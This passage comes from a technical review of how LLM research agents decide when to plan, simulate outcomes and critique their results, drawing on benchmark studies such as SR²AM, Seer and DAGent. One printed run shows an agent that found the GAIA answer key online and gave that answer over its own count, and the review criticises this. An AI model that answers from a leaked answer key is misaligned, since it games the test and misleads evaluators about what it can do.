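| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Model chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
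| 8B, both stages | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, both stages | Model chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Without the imitation stage, the model that could plan scored lower than the one that could not (0.210 against 0.274) and used 21 times as many tokens. With both stages, the small planning model scored slightly higher than the best 70B result (0.387 against 0.379) and used 85% fewer tokens. The gap in score is too small to mean much, and the 70B model had no training on the game. A more useful comparison is with a model of the same size that went through the same two stages without plans, which scored 0.298. Paglieri and colleagues did not train a model to plan on a fixed schedule, so their results don't show that choosing when to plan is better than planning every four steps.

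They also had another language model, GPT-5 mini, judge the plans. Reinforcement learning raised the share of plans that the agent completed within 15 steps from 16% to 20%, and the share it replaced for a good reason, such as meeting a monster, from 35% to 41%. These groups may overlap, because the judge also accepted a replacement as justified if the agent had finished the old plan. At least 39% of the trained agent's plans therefore met neither test. The average gap between plans grew from 13 steps to 23, but the median grew only from 12 to 14, so a few long gaps probably account for most of the increase.

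The formula's token penalty was hard to use in training. Paglieri and colleagues first penalised frequent planning, long responses and invalid actions, but removed the penalties because the agents often stopped planning altogether. In a later test they deducted 0.001 or 0.005 points per planning token, and the agents planned less often and more briefly with little change in their scores. The researchers suggest that a well-trained agent absorbs much of its planning into its weights, similar to how LeCun's agent learns to do in Mode-1 what it first worked out in Mode-2. If so, much of the benefit of written plans comes during training, and an agent may need fewer of them afterwards.

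Written plans also let people read and correct what an agent intends to do, which they can't do if the agent has learned to plan without writing the plans down. When people wrote the plans, the fully trained agent finished Crafter by collecting a diamond, which no agent managed alone. One such success took about 20 attempts. The untrained model and the model with only imitation training followed human plans less reliably.

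### A learned switch outside language models

*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*) compares a learned decision about when to plan with fixed strategies, without using a language model. Its agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible in five simulated tasks, including pushing boxes, steering a robot arm around obstacles and crossing a maze. The agent has a neural network, the *reactive policy*, which picks the next move instantly but was trained on only half of the layouts and often fails on the others. It also has a planner that looks ahead using a perfect model of the world. Each move takes one unit of time, and planning each step takes another half unit, so making and carrying out a ten-step plan takes 15 units.

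Labiosa and Hanna used reinforcement learning to train a small additional network to choose between one reactive move and a short, medium or long plan. The network's inputs were the reactive policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and the network's own previous choice, each for the last four decisions, but not the layout. To measure uncertainty, they trained four copies of the reactive policy and compared their outputs.

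The learned switch beat every fixed strategy on all five tasks. With the robot arm, its average cost was 12.2 units, compared with 30.0 for always writing long plans, the best fixed strategy. In box pushing, where a wrong move can be impossible to undo, its cost was 24.3 units, compared with 44.7 for the best fixed strategy. The margin was small in the task of finding a key and opening a door (25.1 against 27.2), probably because medium-length plans matched its stages. A fixed schedule can come close to a learned decision if its interval suits the task, but the best interval differed from task to task.

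The history of earlier decisions and the uncertainty score were the two most important inputs. Without the history, the average cost over all tasks rose from 24.1 to 43.5, and without the uncertainty score it rose to 36.8. The switch planned less when planning added more to the cost, and it mostly stopped making long plans when moves were partly random. In an experiment on three tasks, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's solutions, and by the end the switch had stopped calling the planner.

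A web-search agent has neither a perfect model of the web nor a measure of its distance from the answer, so uncertainty is the input most likely to have a useful counterpart in web search. Labiosa and Hanna also argue that putting the decision inside the language model, as Paglieri and colleagues do, makes it less adaptable than a separate controller. The same objection applies to SR²AM, but Labiosa and Hanna don't test it on a language model.

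### One decision per question

An agent can also decide whether to plan just once, before it starts. In *A²FM*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a 32-billion-parameter model that reads the question and picks one of three modes for the whole run. In *instant* mode it answers directly. In *reasoning* mode it works through the problem in writing without tools. In *agentic* mode it writes a plan with several parallel subtasks, then searches, reads pages and runs code, summarising progress and adding subtasks as it goes.

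The model first learned by imitation from about 11,000 runs, each starting with the name of its mode. When the right mode for a question was unclear, Chen and colleagues labelled the question with the mode that had been most accurate. Reinforcement learning then refined the choice. Because a model that always picks the same mode produces no evidence about whether another would have worked, the researchers had it attempt each question twelve times, three times in each of three forced modes and three times with a free choice. They forced a mode by inserting a ready-made opening sentence and mode label into the model's response, and they left this text out of the training signal.

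The forced attempts also showed how hard each question was. The reward for an attempt is

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} \times r_{\text{adaptive}} \times r_{\text{format}},$$

where the accuracy and format terms are each 1 or 0. If instant mode succeeds often enough, the question counts as easy, and the middle term is $1 - p^2$ for any other mode, where $p$ is the share of the nine forced attempts that were correct. In all other cases the middle term is 1. Suppose that eight of the nine forced attempts at an easy question were correct. A correct instant answer then earns 1, while a correct answer found by searching earns $1 - (8/9)^2 \approx 0.21$. On a hard question, both would earn 1.

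This reward accounts for computation only indirectly, since it contains no token count. It discourages effort on questions the model can answer from memory, but on harder questions it does not favor short runs over long ones, or reasoning over searching.

Chen and colleagues measure cost per correct answer, which is the average cost of an attempt divided by accuracy. It was $0.00487 when the model chose its own mode, $0.00889 with forced reasoning and $0.00732 with forced tool use, so letting the model choose saved 45.2% and 33.5% respectively. They attribute these figures in one place to SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, and in another to four general-knowledge tests that include it, neither of which tests web search. The savings come largely from the instant mode, which the model used for 61.1% of the easy questions in SuperGPQA and 5.3% of the difficult ones.

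Letting the model choose its mode was less useful on search questions. Forcing tool use on every question worked better than letting the model choose on BrowseComp (14.4% against 13.4%) and on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants (60.7% against 57.3%). Letting it choose worked better on a third test, xbench-DeepSearch (56.0% against 54.0%). Every BrowseComp question needs tools, but the model chose another mode for 6% of them because it overestimated what it already knew. The differences are small, but they show the weakness of a single decision, since a model that has chosen instant mode has no later turn in which to notice its mistake.

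### Decisions during the search

Some agents revise their plans on a schedule rather than deciding when to do so. The agent in *Search More, Think Less* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) writes a plan before its first search, works on several subtasks at once, and revises the plan after every fixed number of steps. On BrowseComp, it was more accurate than an earlier agent, MiroThinker-v1.0, and took 70.7% fewer steps. Parallel searching probably accounts for most of this reduction, since one step can do the work of several, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of the schedule.

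The agent in *DAGent* (2026) plans a network of steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones, and it evaluates each layer of steps after carrying it out. If it marks a result as uncertain or not found, it adds a step to check further, up to a limit. If it accepts a result, it can extend the plan. The results determine what the agent adds, but the review is compulsory, as it is in OpenSearch's agent.

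SR²AM decides on every turn whether to plan, and its larger model makes a new plan on about six turns in seven. This is far more planning than suited the 70B model in Crafter, but steps in the two settings are hard to compare. A step in Crafter may move the agent by one square, while a single search can add thousands of new tokens, any of which might change what the agent should do next.

Recent work on a neighbouring question, whether an agent needs to reason at all on a given turn, suggests that search leaves less room for skipping than other tasks do. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, start from the idea that one piece of reasoning can support several later actions. Their method, RACE, looks for reasoning that a successful run could have done without:

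1. It calculates how likely the model was to take each action in the run, given all the reasoning before it.
2. Starting from the second turn, it deletes that turn's reasoning and recalculates the likelihood of the current action and every later one.
3. It accepts the deletion only if none of these likelihoods falls by more than a set amount.
4. It moves on to the next turn, keeping the accepted deletions.

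This takes much less computation than having the model repeat each turn without its reasoning to see what it does. The model then learns to imitate the shortened runs. During reinforcement learning, when a run's answer is correct, the method avoids reinforcing reasoning that the run did not need. It also trains the model to end its reasoning immediately on turns where that reasoning was not needed.

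Cheng and colleagues tested RACE on a 9-billion-parameter model. On a task of answering questions by retrieving documents, the model got 35.00% right with an average of 822 reasoning tokens, compared with 35.75% and 2,163 tokens after ordinary training. The model skipped reasoning on only 5.8% of its turns. Most of the 62% reduction in reasoning tokens came from shorter reasoning, which reinforcement learning cut from 259 tokens to 117 on the turns where the model did reason. In a web-shopping task, where many steps are routine, the same method skipped reasoning on 55.7% of turns.

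RACE's test of usefulness is also narrower than the planning advantage, because it measures whether the agent would still have taken the same action, not whether more thought would have led to a better one. So an agent that reached the right answer by a wasteful route would learn to repeat that route with less thinking.

*Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (Jung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets a search agent choose on each turn between written reasoning and a short block of *latent* reasoning, four steps of internal computation that produce no text. During training, relying on latent reasoning increases both the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one. Applied to the 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, the method cut the tokens the agent generated by 43.6%, while average accuracy fell from 42.7% to 41.7%. An earlier stage of the same model, which used latent reasoning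 on every turn, scored 40.5%.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the agent wrote out its reasoning on 56% of first turns, 25% of second turns and 16% of third turns. Jung and colleagues take this to mean that the agent writes out an initial plan and then carries it out with little further thought. This fits the formula, because an agent with no plan has the most to gain from one. Most of the other question sets followed the same pattern. On Bamboogle, the agent wrote out its reasoning on 25% of first turns and 61% of second turns, so more of the difficulty in those questions may appear only after the first results. All the searches used a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and runs had at most six turns, so the results are not evidence about replanning in much longer runs. Nobody can read latent reasoning, a drawback that the token count doesn't measure, and Jung and colleagues recommend keeping written reasoning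 where mistakes would be serious.

*DiffuPlan* (2026) trains the timing decision more directly. Its diffusion language model fills in a block of text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. After imitation training, reinforcement learning teaches the model when to search, update its plan, replan or answer. The reward depends only on the final answer and valid formatting, with no separate penalty for planning, so the model must learn its timing from whether the run succeeds.

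### Effort settings in deployed models

Commercial models have a simpler control, an effort setting that limits or encourages reasoning. Deng and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at "xhigh", while Cheng and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at "medium". Deng and colleagues distinguish a configurator from these settings, which the user controls from outside the agent. They also distinguish it from models that learn to adjust their own effort, because those models do so without building an explicit plan.

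Even at a fixed setting, a model may reason on some turns and not others. Cheng and colleagues found that several of the large models they tested sometimes acted without writing any reasoning, although RACE had not trained them to do so. They suggest that capable models can develop this behaviour without special training. On the retrieval task, GPT-5.5 at medium effort got 46.25% right with an average of 557 reasoning tokens. It was the most accurate model in the comparison and used the fewest tokens of those with reported counts. RACE may therefore save fewer tokens in stronger models, which already reason briefly, than it did in a 9-billion-parameter model.

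### Estimating the value of a search

None of these agents puts a number on $V$ during a run. Paglieri and colleagues did use a second, smaller model to estimate future reward, but only while they were training the agent. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Seer*, train a separate model that estimates something close to $V$ while the agent is working. They collected complete research runs from several agents and labelled each partial history with

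$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} R,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the run ended with a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $T - t$ is the number of rounds left, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The value model learned to predict this label from the history alone. A second model learned to predict what a search or page visit would return.

On every round, the agent proposes several actions, the second model predicts their results, and the value model scores the predicted histories. The agent then carries out only the action that this search favours. With this method, average accuracy rose from 8.3% to 18.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 14.2% to 25.2% for a 9-billion-parameter model. RAP, in which the agent's own model predicts and judges the results, scored 8.0% and 13.9%, slightly below the unaided models. Small models, at least, seem to judge the likely results of their own actions poorly unless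 they are trained to do so.

Seer helps even though it looks ahead on every round. Its results probably differ from those in Crafter because Seer discards its imagined branches. The branches take computing time, but they add nothing to the agent's context, so they don't leave the agent with conflicting plans to follow.

The scores could not be used directly in the planning-advantage formula, because they combine the chance of success with the number of rounds left. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, a history certain to succeed in ten rounds would have a score of about 0.35, while one with a 50% chance of succeeding in the next round would have a score of 0.45. Zhou and colleagues say that their scores are meant for ranking histories and are not calibrated probabilities. A configurator could still treat a falling score as a sign that its plan is failing, but Zhou and colleagues use the scores only to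 choose between actions.

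## What a plan contains and how far ahead it looks

An agent that decides to plan must also decide what to write and how many steps to cover. In the Ring-Road run, the smaller SR²AM wrote numbered lists of seven and eight things to do. The larger model's plans are usually much shorter, and unlike those lists, they include a prediction of what each action will lead to.

### The plan format

A plan from the larger model starts with the *current state*, a summary of what the agent knows and still needs. Then come an *action*, its *expected outcome* and the *next action*, and the last two can repeat. Deng and colleagues print an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The question gives an electron's speed and the uncertainty in its position, and asks which of four powers of ten matches the minimum uncertainty in its energy. On the first turn, the model planned as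 follows:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Current state | The goal, the given quantities and a formula for the energy |
| Action | Calculate the energy in Python |
| Expected outcome | A value to compare with the four options |
| Next action | Compare them |
| Expected outcome | One option matches |
| Next action | Give the answer |

By the last turn, the plan had shrunk to the current state and a single action, writing the answer. A planned step can cover several tool calls or only part of one, so it need not correspond to one turn.

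The model reasons freely before it writes the plan, so the plan may only record a choice the model has already made. When Deng and colleagues replaced the fields in the training examples with unstructured text, accuracy fell by just 1.4 percentage points.

### Choosing actions by their predicted results

The format comes from a formula for ideal planning. Let $g$ be the agent's goal, $\hat{s}_t$ its belief state at turn $t$, and $H$ the number of steps in the plan. A path $\tau$ is one series of belief states that the actions might lead through. The best plan is the sequence of actions that achieves

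$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \; \sum_{\tau} P_f(\tau)\, J(\tau).$$

Here $P_f(\tau)$ is the chance of the path according to the world model $f$, which is the product of the chances $p_f$ of its separate steps. The other factor measures how much progress towards the goal the path makes:

$$J(\tau) = \gamma_{t+H}\, V(\hat{s}_{t+H}) + \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \gamma_{t+i}\, r(\hat{s}_{t+i}, g).$$

The formula adds up the rewards $r$ along the way and $V$, the estimated value of the state where the plan ends, all weighted by the factors $\gamma$. The sum over $\tau$ averages this total over all the paths the actions might produce, and the maximum picks the actions with the highest average.

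Suppose the agent in the Ring-Road run looks one step ahead, using invented numbers. A belief state in which it knows the right company is worth 0.9, and one in which it has learned nothing is worth 0.3. A search for the discoverer of Ring-Road has a 0.6 chance of revealing the company, so its average value is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66$. A search for companies founded in 2016 has a 0.1 chance, so its average value is 0.36, and the agent should search for the discoverer first.

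No agent can carry out this calculation in full for web search, because a query can be any string of words and the search engine can return any set of pages. Even with ten candidate queries per step and ten possible results for each, a five-step plan has $100^5$, or ten billion, paths to score. The agent also has no reliable source for $p_f$ or $V$.

SR²AM writes out a single path instead:

$$c_t:\quad \hat{s}_t \xrightarrow{\;a_t\;} \hat{s}_{t+1} \xrightarrow{\;a_{t+1}\;} \cdots \xrightarrow{\;a_{t+H-1}\;} \hat{s}_{t+H}.$$

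In one pass, the language model sums up its situation, proposes actions and predicts their results. The plan lists no alternative actions and contains no probabilities or scores. If the model compares actions in writing, it does so in the free reasoning before the plan. The plan is closer to a forecast for one chosen course of action than to a simulation of several, though Deng and colleagues call this way of planning "simulative reasoning".

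### Why web plans stop after two steps

In the training examples for web questions, Deng and colleagues cut every plan to at most two steps because the results of web actions are very uncertain. A script that applies a known formula will probably return the kind of number the model expects, but a search for an obscure name may return the right page, an unrelated company or nothing, and each result calls for a different next step. Longer plans are also more likely to fail. If each predicted result had a 60% chance of being close enough for the plan to continue, two in a row would hold 36% of the time and five in a row 8%. When a plan fails, its remaining steps are wasted tokens that stay in the context.

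The cut applies only to the training examples, so the trained model can write longer plans, but it rarely does. Deng and colleagues found that the share of turns with a plan of two or more steps rose from 5.3% before reinforcement learning to 14.9% afterwards. The share with no plan fell from 15.6% to 13.6%, so most turns had a single-step plan both before and after. Average plan length grew in every category, least in web search (20.9%) and most in science (32.7%), as one would expect if the model had learned where its predictions are accurate.

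A direct test of the two-step limit found only a small difference. Without the limit in the training examples, accuracy after supervised fine-tuning fell from 66.6% to 65.3%, or about 13 fewer correct answers in 990 runs. The drop may be due to chance, or it may have occurred mainly in the three of the eleven test sets that involve web search, where it would be considerable.

### Noticing a surprise

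A predicted outcome gives the agent something to compare with the real result. For example, in another of Deng and colleagues' printed runs, a GAIA question required the agent to use a US Geological Survey database to find out how many nonindigenous crocodiles were found in Florida from 2000 through 2020. In its first plan, the agent predicted that a search would lead to pages with species and collection data. It found a list of species in the database, but no counts of individual animals. In its next plan, the agent noted the missing counts under its current state, proposed opening the collection records for the Nile crocodile, and included a further search in case those records were not enough.

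The same run also shows how a plan to verify can go wrong. The records listed six Nile crocodiles and one Morelet's crocodile for the period, a total of seven. The agent then planned to look for other species and sources, and its search led to a page holding the GAIA dataset itself, which recorded the answer as 6. The agent answered 6. Deng and colleagues credit the plan's verification step and call the page an authoritative source, but the page contained the benchmark's answer key. The agent dropped a total that its own evidence supported without finding out why the two numbers differed, so the run doesn't show that its checking was sound.

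The predictions are often too vague to be proven wrong. In the electron problem, the agent recalculated the energy and got twice its first value. It had predicted only that the order of magnitude would stay the same, so it carried on. This was harmless because the options were at least a factor of ten apart, but a factor of two would matter in many other problems.

The vagueness comes partly from the training examples. A language model added the plans to finished runs and was told not to mention specific later results, such as search findings or final answers, because the agent could not have known them at the time. SR²AM therefore learned to predict what kind of thing an action will return, and the agent can rarely tell from an expectation such as "relevant pages found" that it is on the wrong track.

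### Lists, parallel goals and growing graphs

A plan can also be an ordered list of sub-questions, in which each answer is needed to form the next question. One such plan is to find the discoverer of Ring-Road, then the company, then its chief executive. Other plans set several goals at once, as in A²FM's agentic mode. For example, once the agent knows the company, it can check the founding year and the chief executive's past in parallel. A *directed acyclic graph* can represent both kinds of plan. Each node is a subtask, each arrow runs from one subtask to another that needs its result, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started.

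The agent in *DAGent* starts with an empty graph. Its planner adds one batch of subtasks at a time, and a plain loop carries out each one. Every subtask returns a short report with its answer, an explanation, the main steps, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and a list of remaining doubts. The planner uses these reports to choose the next batch and allows at most three attempts per line of search. A later subtask sees only the reports of the subtasks it depends on, though it can request details from their full records. The planner finishes by scheduling a subtask that writes the answer from the evidence it has selected.

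To isolate the effect of growing the plan, the researchers also ran the same system with two other ways of planning. One writes a complete graph first and patches it later, and the other writes a single plan and never changes it. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly with Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, without further training. BrowseComp-Plus is a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents. The last row shows a plain loop with one context of up to 109,000 tokens.

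| Type of planning | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow the graph from results | 47.3 | 55.3 | 65.0 |
| Full graph first, then patches | 42.0 | 50.5 | 61.0 |
| One plan, never changed | 33.3 | 42.7 | 55.0 |
| Plain loop | 31.3 | 39.8 | 58.0 |

The agent with an unchanging plan did about as well as the plain loop, so the plan helped little until the agent could revise it. Growing the graph had a smaller advantage over patching it, at eight questions out of 150 on BrowseComp-Plus and four out of 100 on xbench-DeepSearch. Each question was run only once, but growing the graph did better on all three tests. On BrowseComp-Plus, patching the graph also used 40% more tokens than growing it, and 40% of its subtasks contributed nothing to the final answer, compared with 25% for the growing graph.

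Only part of DAGent's lead over the plain loop comes from planning. Removing the rule that limits which reports a subtask can see lowers its BrowseComp-Plus score by 12.6 points, almost as much as removing all replanning (14.0). The full system also uses a lot of tokens, averaging 1.2 million input and output tokens per BrowseComp-Plus question.

### Comparing actions before taking one

DAGent decides what to do next from results it already has. Other agents predict the results of several possible actions and compare them, which is closer to the planning formula. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes this pattern as propose, simulate and score.

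Much of the early work on this idea concerned agents that click through websites, where some mistakes are permanent. One example in *Web Agents with World Models* is an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an agent called WebDreamer to avoid such mistakes. On each turn it goes through four stages:

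1. It proposes several actions, such as clicks or text entries, and discards the irrelevant ones.
2. A language model describes in words how the page would change after each action.
3. Another model call scores each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent averages the scores over several simulations.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest score, looks at the real page and starts again.

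With OpenAI's GPT-4o in all these roles, WebDreamer completed 37% of 100 tasks on live websites, compared with 26% for an agent that acted without simulating. It scored 25.0% against 20.2% on a second set of live tasks, and 23.6% against 17.6% on copies of websites. An agent that explored the copied sites with real clicks, and backtracked when it went wrong, scored 26.2% but took four to five times as long. It also had to reset the site to backtrack, which is impossible on a live one.

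WebDreamer worked best when it looked one step ahead. Simulating two or three steps still beat acting without simulation, but by a smaller margin. Gu and colleagues found that in longer simulations the model proposed actions that were not available on the predicted page. The imagined paths then all looked plausible, and the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones. This supports SR²AM's short web plans, although Gu and colleagues tested a 2024 model on navigating sites rather than answering research questions.

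SiRA, first described in *SimuRA* (Deng, Hou et al., 2025), follows the same pattern but works on summaries instead of pages. A language model turns what the agent sees into a written belief state. A planner proposes high-level actions, a world model predicts the belief state after each, and the agent scores those predictions before it acts. According to the project's website, Sailing Lab's *SiRA*, the success rate on searches for flights that meet set conditions rose from 0% to 32.2%. A comparison with a matched agent that does not simulate is more informative. SiRA completed up to 124% more tasks than that agent, the largest gain among three kinds of task. SiRA simulates even when a step doesn't need it, which SR²AM's configurator is meant to avoid.

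The agent in *ATLAS* explores a website before it starts a task, so its predictions are based partly on pages it has seen. It completed about 63% of tasks on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of tasks on copied websites, compared with 54% for the best earlier system. A search agent cannot explore the whole web in advance.

Seer, the system with a separately trained value model, applies the pattern to research questions. Its second model, the simulator, was trained on about 700,000 real tool calls and their responses. It takes a call, such as a search query, and writes a plausible response. Its input doesn't include the question or the agent's earlier steps, so it works with any agent that uses the same tools. In the experiments the agent proposed between 4 and 32 actions per turn, and Seer looked one step ahead for each.

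With 32 candidates, accuracy on GAIA rose from 13.6% to 41.7% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 22.3% to 50.5% for a 9-billion-parameter one. Larger models gained less. Qwen3.5-397B rose from 68.9% to 72.8% on GAIA and from 34.5% to 42.5% on 200 BrowseComp questions. The agents made about as many real tool calls as they did unaided.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the simulator's errors matter. On each turn, they had the agents make four candidate calls for real and let the value model choose among the actual responses. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 45.6% on GAIA this way, compared with 35.9% when the value model judged simulated responses and 31.1% when it judged the actions with no predicted response. Even imperfect predictions therefore help, but real results help more, at least for small models. Two of the eight models, including the 397-billion-parameter one,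 did slightly better with simulated responses than with real ones.

The value model is a weak judge of individual actions. Zhou and colleagues compared its choices with those of GPT-5.5, which they had given the correct answer. With Qwen3.5-397B on GAIA, the two picked the same action 25% of the time among four candidates and 10% among 32. Random choice would give about 25% and 3%. Several candidates may be equally good, so low agreement does not prove that the choices were bad, but it may explain why more candidates did not always help. In 14 of 40 combinations of model and test, 32 candidates gave lower accuracy than some smaller number.

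### When agents misuse accurate predictions

In WebDreamer and Seer, a program decides when to simulate and acts on the scores. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide when to simulate and how to use the results. They gave nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families an optional tool that showed what an action would do by running it in an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. The tasks were two grid games, navigating a three-dimensional scene and controlling a robot arm.

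Average success fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by 1 or 2 points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the tool in 7% of tasks, while Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them and had the largest drop in success. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate before acting, average performance fell further on every task. The models often repeated the same actions or kept replanning without making progress. Runs with more simulations succeeded less often, although this may partly be because the models simulate more on harder tasks.

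Two design differences probably explain why Seer's agents gained from poor predictions while the agents Qian and colleagues studied did worse with perfect ones. Seer always compares several candidates, whereas Qian and colleagues found that their agents tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it. Seer also discards its imagined results, while the other agents had to distinguish real from simulated results in the same record. SR²AM is closer to the second design because its plans describe one course of action and its predictions stay in the record.

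Deng and colleagues cite this study as evidence that agents need a configurator to decide when to simulate. Optional simulation did less harm than compulsory simulation, but most models did best with none, so the results support this claim only in part. Deng and colleagues also say that adding a reasonably accurate world model to any agent does not make it worse, and they promise a formal proof in a separate paper. The proof would have to assume that the agent uses the predictions well, which most of these nine models did not. However, the models had no training with the tool, whereas SR²AM learns to write and use its plans. The tasks were also visual and quite unlike web search.

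### Whether agents follow their plans

Even a good plan has no effect if the agent ignores it. In the Ring-Road run, the agent's first search did not follow its revised plan. In the electron problem, the plan was to calculate, compare and answer. The agent had its answer on the second turn, but then ran an unplanned web search and two more calculations, the first of which failed because of a missing line of code.

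SR²AM's reward depends on the answer and the format, so training does not directly reward following a plan. Plans and actions do agree in its training examples, because the model that added the plans could see the next action and was told not to contradict it. The trained agent therefore probably does what its plan proposes most of the time, but this does not show that the plan guides the action, since both may follow from the free reasoning that comes before them. A better test would be to change a plan and check whether the action changes. Paglieri and colleagues came close to this when they gave their Crafter agents human-written plans.

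Following a plan exactly is not always desirable either. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) compared a plain loop with six agents that wrote a whole plan using only simulated tool responses and then carried it out unchanged. The 24 tasks each required tools from two or three outside services. All the planning agents chose tool inputs more accurately than the plain loop, and none of their calls failed, while 22.3% of the plain loop's did. Yet the plain loop scored 46.8 out of 100 for meeting the task's requirements, while the planning agents scored between 31.4 and 38.5. It also used the fewest tokens, about 49,000 per task, while one planning agent used as many as 302,000. Five of the six planning agents beat the plain loop on the benchmark's overall score, which gives equal weight to completing the task, choosing tools and planning. All six beat it on a version the paper proposes,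 which also rewards making fewer calls and fewer failed ones. Someone who wants the task done would care more about whether the agent met its requirements. The plain loop made more mistakes, but it could read each error and try again, whereas the planning agents had to continue with plans based on simulated responses.

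## Critiquing plans and results, and knowing when to stop

An agent can only recover from a bad plan if it detects the problem. It can look for problems before it acts, after it receives a result, or before it answers. Like planning, this critique uses tokens, and an agent with overly strict criteria can keep checking long after it has the right answer.

### Three moments for critique

| Moment | What goes in | What comes out |
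|---|---|---|
| Before acting | The question, the record so far and a draft plan | Gaps in the plan and suggested changes, or a go-ahead |
| After a result | The last tool call, its result and what the agent expected | A judgment of whether the result helped, and a next move, such as a reworded query or a new plan |
| Before answering | A candidate answer, the conditions in the question and the evidence | A decision to answer, search further or abstain |

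Critiquing a plan before acting can reveal omissions and badly ordered steps, as it did in the Ring-Road run, but it cannot show whether a search will return anything useful, because the agent has no new evidence yet.

A critique made after a result can use new evidence, but the agent has to judge that evidence correctly. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that small agents often trust the first snippets they see too readily. Its method trains the agent to score its own queries and search results. During training, an outside verifier labels which ones help reach the correct answer, and the agent earns more reward when its scores agree with those labels. The agent can then run without the verifier, which would be expensive to call on every question.

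An agent checking its candidate answer needs the option to abstain, as well as to accept or reject it. A prompt in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tells the model to treat any proposed answer as a hypothesis, decide whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or leaves it unresolved, and abstain if the evidence is insufficient.

### Reflection in the two versions of SR²AM

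To create training examples for the smaller SR²AM, Deng and colleagues ran the reflection step as a separate prompted module, which the configurator could call like a tool. The module received the question and the earlier tool calls and results, and returned a list of problems and suggested corrections. They prompted it to find mistakes in previous calls and results, which suits critiquing a result after it arrives. However, they prompted the configurator to call the module straight after planning, when a new run has no calls or results to review.

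Another module was meant to interpret each result, but Deng and colleagues dropped it for web questions after finding that different sets of modules worked better for different tasks. The prescribed order for these questions therefore included a critique of the plan but no later critique, which probably explains why the reflection step appeared only once in the Ring-Road run.

The larger SR²AM has no reflection module or critique tag. It was trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model that often checks its own work while reasoning. The language model that annotated this reasoning added plans but did not mark critiques, so the larger SR²AM's critiques can appear anywhere in its free reasoning. In the dodecagon problem, it rejected the answer of 66 because the website's method was flawed, then recorded the flaw in its next plan.

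This arrangement lets the model criticise its work at any time, but it makes critique hard to study. Researchers can count the smaller model's critiques and could train a version without them, while neither is easy with the larger model. Deng and colleagues did not train a matching agent without reflection at either size, so evidence on what critique adds has to come from other systems.

### Can a model correct itself?

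In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent attempts a task and receives a signal from its environment, such as success or failure. It turns the signal into a written lesson, which it reads before its next attempt. The method raised success by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds in AlfWorld, a text-based household game, and by 20% on HotpotQA.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines *intrinsic* self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. The models tested struggled to correct their reasoning this way and sometimes did worse after trying.

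The two results are compatible because a Reflexion agent learns from its environment whether it failed, whereas a model reviewing its own answer has to find the mistake using the same knowledge that produced it. An agent answering a user's question usually has to find its mistakes the second way, since nobody tells it that its first answer was wrong.

Later comparisons of Reflexion with the plain loop have the same limitation. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, ran both methods with eight models, again with an evaluator scoring each attempt. On 55 HotpotQA questions, Reflexion raised accuracy from 29.1% to 34.6% for GPT-4o and from 43.6% to 54.6% for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. Across all nine kinds of task, though, the stronger reasoning models generally gained less from reflection and got most of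 the benefit in one or two rounds, while ordinary models often needed four or five. The reasoning models may already do much of the reviewing while they reason, as the larger SR²AM does.

A search agent can search for outside feedback on its answers. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) describes DeepVerifier, which checks an answer by asking small questions about its likely weak points and investigating each one. The paper compares the full system with versions that lacked one of its parts, using finished runs of a web agent. The version without the verification part was right about every answer it flagged as wrong, but it missed many wrong answers because it accepted invented facts and overconfident claims. The full version best balanced false alarms against missed errors and improved F1 by 12% to 48% over the reduced versions.

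A verifier can also wrongly trust the agent's account of its own work. To guard against this, *FineVerify* (2026) instructs the verifier to search for evidence on each part of the question. The verifier may use the agent's explanation to think of queries but not as evidence. If the documents it finds are weak or ambiguous, it must record that it found no support.

Searching again helps only if the new search finds something. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested this with claims whose supporting documents were known. A single round of searching missed part of the evidence for 19 claims about Wikipedia material, although the collection contained all of it. Agents that could decide to search again completed the evidence for at most three claims in each of the study's datasets. Their small gains in accuracy came largely from claims whose correct verdict was "not enough information"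 or "conflicting evidence". Running the single-round system a second time changed its accuracy by two to five points, about as much as the agents' advantage. A useful critique of a factual answer needs outside evidence, but a critic that can search does not always find it.

### Reviewing finished attempts

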